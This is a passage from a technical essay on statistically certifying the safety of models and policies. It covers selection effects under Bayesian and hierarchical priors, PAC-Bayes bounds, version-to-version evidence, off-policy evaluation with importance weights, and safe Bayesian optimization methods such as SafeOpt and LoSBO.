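Many Bayesians say that none of this applies to them. The statistician Philip Dawid gave their argument in 1994. A posterior already conditions on all the data, and the choice of candidate is a function of the data. Learning which candidate was chosen therefore adds nothing, and its posterior is the same as if the tester had picked it in advance. Dawid called this a *selection paradox* because the argument seems to ignore that a candidate can win by luck and then do worse later.

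The argument is correct, but it requires a prior that describes all the candidates together, and data from all of them.

Suppose developers run 1,000 projects. Each project trains ten variants of one base model, tests each on 299 fresh trials, and releases one that causes no harm in its trials. In half the projects, every variant has a true harm rate of 0.1%, and in the other half, every variant's rate is just above 1%.

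A tester who looks only at the clean variant and puts a uniform prior on its harm rate gets a 4.9% posterior probability of violation, which is low enough to certify the variant. But nearly all of the 500 safe projects and about 199 of the unsafe ones produce a clean variant, so 28% of the released models are unsafe.

Knowing the overall proportions is not enough to fix this. A tester who knows that half of all variants are unsafe, but treats them as unrelated, computes a 6.3% chance that a clean variant is unsafe. This is correct for a clean variant picked at random from all the projects. But a safe project has about seven clean variants and releases only one, while an unsafe project with any clean variants usually has just one, so unsafe models are much more common among releases than among clean variants overall.

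A *hierarchical prior* has two levels. Here, the first gives the base model an even chance of being safe or unsafe, and the second gives all ten variants the corresponding harm rate. The nine unreleased variants therefore count as evidence about the released one. With 2,990 total trials, the tester certifies if there are ten harms or fewer. Unsafe projects average about 30 harms, so the tester certifies fewer than one in 10,000 of them, but almost all safe projects. The result needs no correction for the ten attempts, because the calculation already includes the failed ones.

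Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulates how selection affects credible intervals, using the kind of data that geneticists screen. He drew 100,000 true effects in two stages, first choosing how widely an effect could vary and then drawing the effect itself, and added noise to each. A standard screening rule selected the 932 most striking results. With a flat prior, 95% credible intervals contained 95.1% of all the true effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. With the two-stage prior that generated the effects, the intervals contained 95.3% of the selected ones without any adjustment for selection.

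The flat prior fails because it treats a huge effect as no less plausible than a small one, so the analysis makes no allowance for luck in a striking result. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid accepted that any Bayesian analysis is unreasonable if it gives similar answers to an unreasonable frequentist one. He didn't think this exposed a flaw in Bayesian updating. In the running example, the uniform prior's test differs from Clopper–Pearson's by one trial. A developer who uses the uniform prior and claims to need no correction has the same 40% chance of certifying at least one of ten barely unsafe candidates.

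An estimate of the winning candidate's effect that leaves out the other candidates' data can be too high, even when the prior is right. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, work through an example from the statistician Stephen Senn. Ten treatments belong to one class, and half of the variation in their effects is common to the class. The measurements are noisy, and the best treatment scores 3.25. From that score alone, its expected effect is 0.65. If the analyst also accounts for its being the highest of ten, the estimate drops to 0.40, because the other nine must have scored lower and that lowers the estimate for the whole class. If the analyst has all ten scores, being told which was highest changes nothing, as Dawid said. The adjustment also disappears if the treatments have nothing in common and the measurement errors are independent.

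Whether the posterior needs adjusting for selection also depends on how the search was run. Theorem 2.1 of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) shows that the ordinary posterior needs no adjustment when each true value is drawn together with its data and the analyst then selects among the pairs. Yekutieli contrasts this with drawing one true value and then redrawing its data until the result qualifies. In his example, a student's ability and the error in measuring it both have standard deviation 1, and only students with positive scores qualify. For a score of 1, the predicted ability is 0.5 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. A developer who reruns the test on one candidate until it passes, and reports only the last run, is in the second case.

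A hierarchical prior on harm rates doesn't help with the developer who patched 30 prompts. The patched candidate will pass the old test whatever its true harm rate p, so the likelihood is the same for every p and the posterior should equal the prior. The usual formula gives 4.9% only because it assumes the candidate was independent of the test prompts. A Bayesian can reuse the data only by modelling how the developer used them to build the candidate, and hardly anyone could specify that model.

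Testers may also disagree about the hierarchical prior, which specifies how much the variants have in common. If the tenth variant fixed a flaw in the first nine, counting all their failures against it would be unfair. But a developer whose first nine variants failed has a strong incentive to claim that the variants have very little in common.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use a prior but keep a frequentist guarantee. The prior P is a distribution over models, not over harm rates, and reflects which models the developer expects to choose. The developer must set P before seeing the certifying data, but the guarantee holds even if P is wrong.

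With a finite list of candidates, the method is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. Each candidate c gets δ × P(c), and because the prior adds up to one, the shares add up to δ, here 5%. A candidate with a prior weight of 50% needs 368 clean trials, one with 10% needs 528, and one with 0.1% needs 986. A developer who put the weight on the wrong candidates has to run more trials, but the chance of certifying an unsafe one is still at most 5%.

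The general version covers infinitely many models. After seeing the data, the developer chooses any distribution Q over models and draws a model from Q at random for each use. A common form of the bound holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data:

kl(r, R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n.

Here r is the average harm rate of Q's models on the n trials, and R is their true average rate. The function kl(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) measures the gap between the two rates. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior P, and it equals ln(1/P(c)) when Q puts all its weight on a single candidate c. If no harms occur, kl(0, R) = −ln(1 − R), so certifying a 1% tolerance takes 693 trials when Q equals P. It takes 937 when Q puts all its weight on one of ten equally likely candidates. That is more than Bonferroni's 528 because the bound also covers every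 possible mixture of the candidates.

Since the bound holds for every Q, the developer can read the transcripts and choose Q based on them. But the bound still penalizes the patched candidate, because the prior is fixed before testing shows which 30 prompts fail. If there are a million possible prompts and the prior treats every set of 30 patches as equally likely, each patched prompt adds about 11 to KL(Q‖P) and so requires roughly 1,100 more clean trials.

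The same term makes the bounds hard to use for large neural networks. If training moves Q so far from P that KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, certification takes about half a million trials even if none of them shows harm. Developers can reduce the KL term by choosing P with separate data, but this brings back a form of data splitting. The bounds also limit only the average rate of harm over Q. If half of Q's models do harm at a rate of 2% and the rest never do, the average is 1%, and a developer who draws one model and keeps it has an even chance of releasing an unsafe one.

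### Carrying evidence to a new version

When a developer updates a certified system, the old test data come from the previous version, so a frequentist test of the new version starts again without them. That seems wasteful when the change is small. A Bayesian can carry evidence over by stating how the two versions are related.

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor gives a probability θ that the old version met its engineering goal ε, a floor p_l that no system can beat, and a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst prior that fits these beliefs has three scenarios:

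- Both versions meet the goal, with harm rates of exactly ε. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both versions are just above the tolerance p0. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is as safe as possible, at p_l, and the new one is just above p0. This has probability 1 − φ.

After m clean trials on the old version and n on the new one, the lowest posterior probability that the new version is within the tolerance is

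A / (A + B + C), where

A = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n),

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^(m + n),

C = (1 − φ)(1 − p_l)^m (1 − p0)^n.

If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the first scenario disappears and no amount of testing is enough.

In the self-driving example, 90% prior confidence and 69 million fatality-free miles were enough to certify the old version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million by the paper's graph (177 million by the formula), more than twice what the old version needed.

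Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a goal a hundred times stricter than the human fatality rate, but claims only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If confidence in that weaker claim is 80%, the third scenario starts with a probability of 20%. Miles driven by the old version can't reduce that probability, because a nearly perfect old version would have driven them without a fatality. If the assessor has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, it makes more sense to state that and use the one-version formula.

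The same is true in the running example. With a goal of 0.01%, a floor of one in a million, θ = 90% and 76 clean trials on the old version, the new version needs 20 clean trials at φ = 99% and 192 at φ = 80%. More testing of the old version can reduce these numbers only to a limit.

| Clean trials on the old version | Clean trials needed on the new version, φ = 80% |
|---|---|
| 76 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 180 |
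| 10,000 | 270 |
| 100,000 | 1,166 |

A system that exactly met the goal would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 clean trials, while one at the floor would have a 99% chance. So a very long clean record favours the third scenario, in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one is unsafe. This happens because the assessor hasn't said how likely rates between the floor and the goal are, so the analysis assumes the worst case. An assessor with a record that long could reasonably add a belief about those rates.

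The result depends heavily on φ, so a value of 99% needs evidence. A developer could count how often past updates made things worse. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of updates do so would take 299 updates with no regressions, and each update would need enough testing to show that it was no worse than the previous version.

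## Certifying a policy from logged data

Testing a new policy usually means running it, which a developer may want to avoid until there is evidence that it is safe. For example, a hospital can't try hundreds of insulin settings on patients to see which ones do harm, but it has records of what happened under the settings its doctors chose. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

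### Reweighting the records

Suppose an assistant either answers a request itself or passes it to a person. The old policy answers 2% of requests, chosen at random, and the new policy would answer 50%. Direct answers are therefore 25 times too rare in the log, so the developer counts each one as 25 records. Passed requests are too common, so each counts as 0.51 of a record. These numbers are *importance weights*:

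w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy.

If X is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the average of wX estimates the new policy's harm rate. Say direct answers do harm at a rate h₁ and passed requests at a rate h₂. The expected value of wX is then

0.02 × 25 × h₁ + 0.98 × 0.51 × h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂,

which is the new policy's harm rate.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one log. If 2% of direct answers cause harm and passed requests never do, the old policy's harm rate is 0.04% and the new one's is 1%. A log of 1,000 requests has about 20 direct answers, and 67% of such logs contain no harmful answers and so give an estimate of zero. One harmful answer raises the estimate to 2.5%, so no log of this size can give an estimate close to the true 1%.

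Large weights also widen the bounds. The table shows how much harm-free data each bound needs to certify a 1% tolerance at δ = 5%.

| Bound | Trials of the new policy itself | Records of the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 299 | 7,488 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 | 21,520 |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | about 9.4 million |

The largest weight is 25, so the old policy takes every action at least 1/25 as often as the new one. If the new policy's harm rate is above 1%, the old policy's must therefore be above 0.04%. The exact requirement for ruling out such a rate is 7,488 records without harm. The Hoeffding requirement grows with the square of the largest weight, so it rises by a factor of 625.

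When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights for each decision. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 decisions is about 38.

### A bound that tolerates huge weights

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns importance weighting into a frequentist test for sequences of decisions. The test gives a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected return, where the return is a score for the whole sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

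The problem shows up in a simplified version of "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. With 20 decisions per run, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. In 100,000 runs, the largest that occurred was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so its 95% lower bound on the return was about minus 5.8 million. Empirical Bernstein gave about minus 130,000. Both bounds are valid but uninformative, because the return was already known to be at least zero.

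The algorithm caps the weighted returns. Lowering the largest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The margin widens again as the cap rises, but a low cap discards real return. The algorithm chooses the cap using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to. In the mountain car example, the best cap was about 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

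Another test of the method used a simulator of a large company's website, built from real visitor data. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million visitor records, the lower bound on the new policy's average reached 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in about a week, which few hospitals could do.

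They computed the bound again at five million and six million records, after deploying the new policy in the simulator. The 95% confidence applies to each bound separately, as with other repeated looks. They also plotted the confidence for every possible lower bound and gave this frequentist result a Bayesian reading, writing that the curve "bounds the probability of different levels of degradation in performance".

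*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turned the bound into a release rule with a Seldonian guarantee. The constraint is a minimum level of performance set by the user.

### Bounding harm is different from bounding return

A developer can safely cap the weighted returns, but capping the weighted harms lowers the estimated harm rate and makes the new policy look safer than it is.

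The same problem arises when the old policy never took an action, because the log has no record of it to reweight. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound on return remains valid in this case, because missing actions count as earning nothing. In an estimate of harm, however, they count as harmless, so a new policy could do harm every time it takes one and the weighted harm rate would still be zero.

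The developer can fix both problems by weighting the clean records and requiring the lower bound on the clean rate to be at least 99%. Capped or missing records then count against the new policy. But this needs far more data, because the weights vary from record to record even when nothing goes wrong. In the two-action example, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 910,000 clean records instead of 21,520. If the old policy took every relevant action and the largest weight is modest, weighting the harms without capping the weights needs much less data.

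Another way to limit the weights is to keep the new policy close to the old one. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment does this with the two settings of the insulin formula described earlier. The old policy draws both settings at random from a square range, and the new policy draws them from a smaller square inside it. If the smaller square has a third of the area, a recorded day gets a weight of 3 if its settings fall inside that square and 0 otherwise. When the algorithm could also choose the size and shape of the new range, it picked a range so small that it contained only a few days of data, which had gone well but were too few to be good evidence. The tutorial therefore fixed the area at one third.

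With δ = 5%, this algorithm never returned a range that broke the safety constraint in 100 simulated trials at each amount of data. It sometimes returned a new range with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to do so every time. All the trials used the same simulated patient, chosen because their blood sugar was less volatile than other patients'.

### Adding a model of the outcomes

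Data requirements this large rule out some uses. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the exact bounds are impractical in robotics, where data are scarce, and describes approximate bootstrap bounds as an alternative. Another approach is to reduce the noise before computing a bound.

A *doubly robust* estimator uses a model to predict each outcome and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. For a single decision, each record's score is

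predicted outcome under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the action taken).

If the developer knows the old policy's probabilities, the estimate is right on average even when the model is bad, as long as the model was fitted to separate data. A good model makes the errors small, so the large weights multiply smaller numbers. In the two-action example, a perfect model reduces the variance of the weighted clean outcomes from about 11.5 to 0.25. It hardly changes the variance of the weighted harms, which is already about 0.25, because even a perfect model can't predict which individual answers will do harm. Thomas and Brunskill extended this estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported errors that were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing methods.

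*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses a doubly robust estimator where one agent has to work with unfamiliar partners. An example is a warehouse robot among other robots whose software its owner can't change. The developer supplies logs, several candidate policies, and a list of ways the partners might behave. The algorithm uses part of the logs to work out which behaviour on the list best fits each partner and to predict outcomes. It uses the rest to compute a lower bound on each candidate's good behaviour, with δ divided by the number of candidates. It then returns the passing candidate with the highest estimated reward.

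The experiments covered two versions of the algorithm, one with the capped bound from 2015 and one with a Student t bound. In a two-player form of blackjack, where good behaviour meant choosing the same action as the partner, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned a policy. The t version occasionally returned a bad policy when data were very scarce, but the capped version never did. In a harder game, where two players collect food together, neither version returned a bad policy in 30 runs at each dataset size, but 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

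The formal guarantee also appears to have a gap. The capped bound requires scores that are never negative, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to each one. The constant they print doesn't depend on the weights, so it may be too small. In the two-action example it would be 3, but a harmful direct answer would score about −23.5. They also assume that partners behave the same way whatever the new policy does, which would be false if the other robots learned to give way to a reckless one.

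### The Bayesian route

A Bayesian can avoid importance weights by estimating what each action does and then calculating how the new policy would perform. For a sequence of decisions, this requires the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The usual prior for these probabilities is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. As with the Beta, the developer updates it by adding the observed counts to its parameters. With three possible next states, a uniform Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior and counts of 3, 2 and 5 give a Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior.

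Petrik and Russell use this posterior to find a policy with a high guaranteed return:

1. For each state and action, draw many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior and take their average.
2. Draw a region around the average that leaves out at most δ/(SA) of the posterior, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
3. Find the policy with the highest return under the worst transition probabilities in these regions.

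Dividing by SA is a Bonferroni correction. It makes all the regions correct at once with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. One of the paper's examples has 20 states, two actions and δ = 10%, so each of the 40 regions can leave out only 0.25% of its posterior. The example uses 1,000 samples for each state and action, so only two or three samples determine the size of each region.

For one fixed policy, a Bayesian developer doesn't need this division. They can draw complete sets of transition probabilities from the posterior, compute the policy's return under each, and take the 5th percentile of those returns.

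Petrik and Russell found another source of unnecessary caution. A region that contains the true probabilities gives a safe bound for any values assigned to the next states. But a policy needs a safe bound only for its own values, so only errors that would overstate its return matter. Their method starts with one set of values, builds the smallest regions that are safe for it, and finds the best policy. If the regions aren't safe for that policy's values, the method adds those values to the ones the regions must be safe for and tries again. It may never finish, in which case it can fall back on the ordinary credible regions.

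### What the 2019 experiments tested

In Petrik and Russell's simplest experiment, one action led to one of five states with fixed values from 1 to 5. They simulated 200 datasets at each sample size and computed 95% lower bounds. Bounds from the Hoeffding regions and the ordinary credible regions never exceeded the true value. Bounds from the adapted regions exceeded it about 5% of the time, as intended.

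They drew the true probabilities from the same uniform Dirichlet prior that the analysis used. The result therefore shows that the adapted method computes its credible bound correctly, and that the bound fails almost as often as the allowed error rate permits. Like the benchmark simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it doesn't show how often the bound fails when the prior is wrong.

The next experiment used RiverSwim, a standard problem about swimming against a current, with one fixed set of true probabilities. None of the robust methods violated the safety requirement in 100 repetitions. This is some evidence about how they perform when the true probabilities weren't drawn from the prior, but the experiment tested only one set of probabilities and used RiverSwim's own division of δ instead of a 40-fold or similar correction.

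The follow-up *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) changed the shape of the regions to suit the values of the states. On RiverSwim at 95% confidence, the best Bayesian method guaranteed a return of about 21,600 and the best frequentist one about 7,200. An overly optimistic prior would also raise the guaranteed return, so a fair comparison also needs to measure how often the true return falls below the guarantee when the prior doesn't match the truth.

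A mismatched prior could fail because of how the developer divides the possible outcomes. Suppose a developer sorts the results of a request into 201 outcomes, one of them harmful, and uses a uniform Dirichlet prior. The prior on the harm rate is then the earlier Beta(1, 200), whose shortest test passes a barely unsafe candidate 37% of the time. If the developer merges the 200 safe outcomes into one, the prior on the harm rate becomes uniform and the pass rate falls to 5%. The "uniform" prior is much more optimistic about harm when the safe outcomes are described in more detail.

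### The Robins–Ritov argument

In the two-action example, the Bayesian and frequentist methods give similar bounds. After 1,000 clean records with 20 direct answers, uniform priors on the two harm rates give a credible bound of about 6.7% for the new policy. The exact weighted bound is 7.5%. The Bayesian calculation uses only the number of direct answers in the log, not the old policy's 2% rate of answering.

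The statisticians James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov argued in 1997 that ignoring these probabilities can be a serious mistake when cases rarely repeat. Suppose every request is different, and the new policy would answer all of them directly. The old policy answered half of the requests with probability 90% and the other half with probability 10%. Direct answers do harm 0.1% of the time in the first half and 3% of the time in the second, so the new policy's harm rate would be 1.55%.

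Only a tenth of the direct answers in the log come from the wary group, so the overall harm rate among logged direct answers is 0.39%. A Bayesian analyst who sees no pattern in the requests and treats the harm rates as unrelated to the old policy's choices is in effect putting a prior on one overall harm rate, and would estimate it at about 0.39%. With a uniform prior and 6,000 records, about 3,000 of them direct answers, the analyst would certify the new policy about 99% of the time, and more data would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Importance weighting counts each answer from the wary group ten times and each of the others 1.11 times, which gives an estimate of 1.55% on average.

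*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the general argument. The likelihood of the log is a product of two factors, one containing the harm rates and the other the old policy's action probabilities. If the priors on the harm rates and the action probabilities are independent, the second factor cancels from the posterior for the harm rates, just as the stopping rule did earlier. That posterior therefore doesn't depend on the action probabilities, even if the developer knows them exactly.

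Robins and Ritov proved that no method that ignores known action probabilities can be *uniformly consistent* in this setting. For such a method, no single log size makes large errors unlikely for every combination of harm rates and action probabilities. The weighted average is uniformly consistent, provided the action probabilities stay above some fixed minimum. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) applies the result to randomised trials, where the design fixes the probabilities and they can be used to construct a valid confidence interval. The same is true of a log from a policy that randomises its actions and records the probabilities.

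The debate has been long. The reference list of *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a critical review, includes a 2012 contribution called "Robins-Wasserman, round N".

Bayesians can reply that the problem is the independent prior. If the old policy treated some requests more cautiously, there was probably a reason, so a sensible analyst would expect those requests to be riskier. In the example, giving the two groups separate harm rates is enough to recover the right answer. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) describes a more general Bayesian method that models both the actions and the outcomes and has good frequentist properties. It also reports the objection that action probabilities are an unnatural part of a Bayesian model of how the data arose.

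In *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, Ritov (2025) accepts that Bayesian procedures can match the frequentist estimators but denies that their priors represent anyone's beliefs. He calls them "frequentist procedures using Bayesian technique". One of his reasons is that such a prior may have to change when the question changes, even though the analyst's knowledge has stayed the same.

His objection is weak in the example, because a developer could honestly believe that the old policy avoided risky requests. It is stronger when the developer has several new policies to evaluate. Grouping requests by the old policy's probabilities works for a new policy that answers everything. But if another new policy would answer only some requests in each group, and those are riskier than the rest, the grouping gives the wrong harm rate for that policy. The developer would have to group the requests by that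 policy's choices as well.

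## Testing constraints while the algorithm explores

A log has no results for actions the old policy never took. Someone eventually has to try them, and on a physical machine or a patient, one bad try can do lasting damage. In *safe exploration*, an algorithm looks for better settings by trial and error, but it runs a safety test before every trial and tries only settings that pass. The setting being tested may have no results of its own yet.

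### A drone with eleven settings

Suppose a developer is tuning a drone's controller with a dial that goes from 0 to 10. Each setting x has an unknown performance score f(x), and the drone crashes if the score is below 0. The developer knows that setting 0 is safe and wants to find the best score without crashing the drone while searching.

Results at one setting help predict the score at another only if the two scores are related. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over whole functions that describes this relation. It gives the score at each setting a normal distribution, and a function called the *kernel* specifies the correlation between the scores at any two settings. In this example, each score has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between scores at settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/18). The correlation is 0.95 for neighbouring settings, 0.80 for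 settings two apart and 0.25 for settings five apart.

Measured scores then give a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. After one exact measurement y, at a setting whose correlation with x is r, they are

μ(x) = r × y and σ(x) = √(1 − r²).

With several measurements, the formulas use matrices but follow the same logic.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this posterior to explore safely. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have applied it to controllers, robots and deep brain stimulation. For each setting, SafeOpt computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), and it adds the setting to a *safe set* if the whole interval is above the safety threshold. It then tries the setting with the widest interval among the safe settings that might have the best score or enlarge the safe set. With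 β = 2 and exact measurements, three steps might go as follows.

1. The drone flies at setting 0 and scores 1.5. The estimate at setting 2 is 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so its interval runs from just above 0 to 2.40. The interval at setting 3 starts at −0.68. The safe set is 0 to 2.
2. The algorithm tries setting 2, and the drone scores 2.0. The interval at setting 4 is now 0.75 to 2.59, and the one at setting 5 is −0.10 to 2.66. The safe set grows to 0 to 4.
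3. The algorithm tries setting 4, and the drone scores only 0.9. This lowers the estimate at setting 5 to 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.48. The algorithm can't rule out a crash there, so it stays between 0 and 4.

(The original SafeOpt also uses a limit on how steeply the score can change. Some popular versions leave it out, as this example does.)

### Two sources of β

A Bayesian treats the Gaussian process as a real prior. After the first flight, the posterior probability of a crash at setting 2 is about 2%, because the estimate is two standard deviations above 0. The posterior already accounts for how the algorithm chose the setting, so a Bayesian can add up these probabilities over successive tries. To keep the total chance of a crash within 5% over 20 tries, the algorithm can limit each try to a 0.25% chance, which requires β = 2.8.

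Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, choose β this way for machines whose stored energy an algorithm learns from data. Their multiplier is √(2 ln(1/η)) for a band that contains the true value at one state with posterior probability 1 − η, or 2.4 if η is 5%. They need a wider band to cover every state at once, and the resulting guarantee is a posterior probability.

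A frequentist assumes that the drone has one fixed score function and that only the measurement noise is random. SafeOpt's original guarantee is of this kind. The band must contain the whole function, at every setting and every step, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that achieves this:

β = B + (R / √λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the Gaussian process, and K contains the kernel values for every pair of tried settings. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies, relative to the kernel. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm.)

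If the measurements are exact, the noise term disappears and β equals B. In the drone example, β = 2 can therefore mean either that a crash at setting 2 has a 2% posterior probability or, provided that the function's norm is at most 2, that a crash there is impossible. Noise adds little to β in the main experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, where B is 10. By the formula, over 20 tries the noise term adds at most about 1.

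### The norm bound as a substitute for a prior

A function that scores 1.5 at setting 0 and −1 at setting 2 has a norm of at least 4. A developer who assumes a norm of at most 2 therefore rules out such a drop before the drone takes off. If the developer allows a norm of 4, the drop remains possible, so the drone shouldn't try setting 2 after the first flight.

The Gaussian process also penalises large norms. On the 11 settings, its prior density for a list of scores is proportional to exp(−N²/2), where N is the smallest norm of any function with those scores. The prior therefore makes a large N improbable, whereas the norm bound rules out any N above the bound.

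The two assumptions still conflict. Under the prior, the squared norm N² averages 11 for a dial with 11 settings, so a typical norm is about 3.3, and only about 3% of functions have a norm of 2 or less. With 101 settings, a typical norm is about 10. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* that the norm is infinite on a continuous dial. Someone who believed the prior would therefore have to reject every norm bound.

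Data can refute a norm bound but can't confirm it. The smoothest function through the drone's first score has a norm of 1.5. The smallest possible norm rises to 2.0 with the second score and 2.6 with the third. These are lower limits on the true norm, so the third score rules out a bound of 2. By then, the drone has already flown at two settings that the algorithm chose with β = 2. The scores give no upper limit, because the function could have a huge spike at an untried setting.

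Fiedler and colleagues review many ways of expressing the norm, for example as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation, but they know of none that lets an engineer turn realistic knowledge into a numerical bound, except in trivial cases. A very high bound can stop the search altogether, so it isn't a safe default either. In the drone example, any β above 4.4 excludes even setting 1, and the drone never leaves setting 0.

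### What happens when people guess β

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a theoretically valid β. Programmers usually set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

To see whether this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 noisy datasets for each. On average, the band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 27% of datasets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 tries per run. The versions of SafeOpt that used the formula had δ = 1%.

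| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with an unsafe try, average | Runs with an unsafe try, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Formula, norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

With β = 2, more than a quarter of runs on the worst function were unsafe. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for that function too, so it isn't enough that the average violation rate looks tolerable.

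Even with the correct norm, which a real user wouldn't know, almost a third of runs got stuck at the start. The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues report that when its length scale was four times too long, unsafe tries occurred in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the rate across all runs can't exceed the rate for the worst function.

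Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a norm bound. They recommend a method called LoSBO, which uses a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the noise. After a score y at one setting, it allows another setting at distance d only if

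y − E − L × d ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The Gaussian process now only helps to choose among settings that already pass this test. A bad prior can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. With exact measurements and a slope limit of 0.75 per setting, the drone would have the same safe sets as before after the first two flights. After the third, the algorithm would also allow setting 5, since 0.9 − 0.75 is above 0.

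LoSBO had no unsafe tries in the experiments, and almost every run started. But the researchers took the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, so the experiments don't show what happens when an engineer has to guess it. An engineer can get a plausible slope limit from physics or a good simulator, but estimating it from real trials would require trials already known to be safe.

Others have tried to estimate the norm instead of guessing it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data collected during the search, assuming only that the norm is finite. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Data alone can't exclude a spike at an untried setting, so any guarantee based on an estimated norm needs a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

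### Three kinds of guarantee

Some methods rely less on the prior, but their guarantees differ. The table shows what each kind of guarantee permits over 1,000 tries with a 5% limit.

| Guarantee | Exact statement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability safety | Pr(every try is safe) ≥ 1 − δ | a 5% chance of one or more unsafe tries |
| Limited violation rate | unsafe tries / T ≤ α, for T tries | 50 unsafe tries in every run |
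| Limited expected harm | E[harm on a try] ≤ α | an average of 50 harmful tries, which could mean 1,000 in one run out of 20 and none in the others |

**High-probability safety.** Neiswanger and Ramdas use the Gaussian process as a "working prior" that may be wrong. They apply the prior-posterior ratio from the section on looking at results early to whole functions instead of harm rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting confidence set contains the true function at every step, however the algorithm chooses what to try. If the algorithm tries only settings that are safe for every function in the set, the chance that it ever tries an unsafe one is at most δ.

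As with harm rates, a wrong prior only makes the set larger. In one illustration, Neiswanger and Ramdas drew a function from one Gaussian process and analysed it with another. The ordinary posterior band was overconfident after three observations and still overconfident after 60. The new band was very wide at first and narrowed with more observations.

The method still requires normally distributed noise with a known variance and a limit on the functions under consideration, such as a bound on their norm or slope. Without that limit, the drone's scores at settings 0, 2 and 4 would not restrict its possible score at setting 5. Neiswanger and Ramdas reply that the limit differs from a prior because it assigns no probabilities to the functions it permits. That is an advantage, but the developer still has to supply a number that is hard to check.

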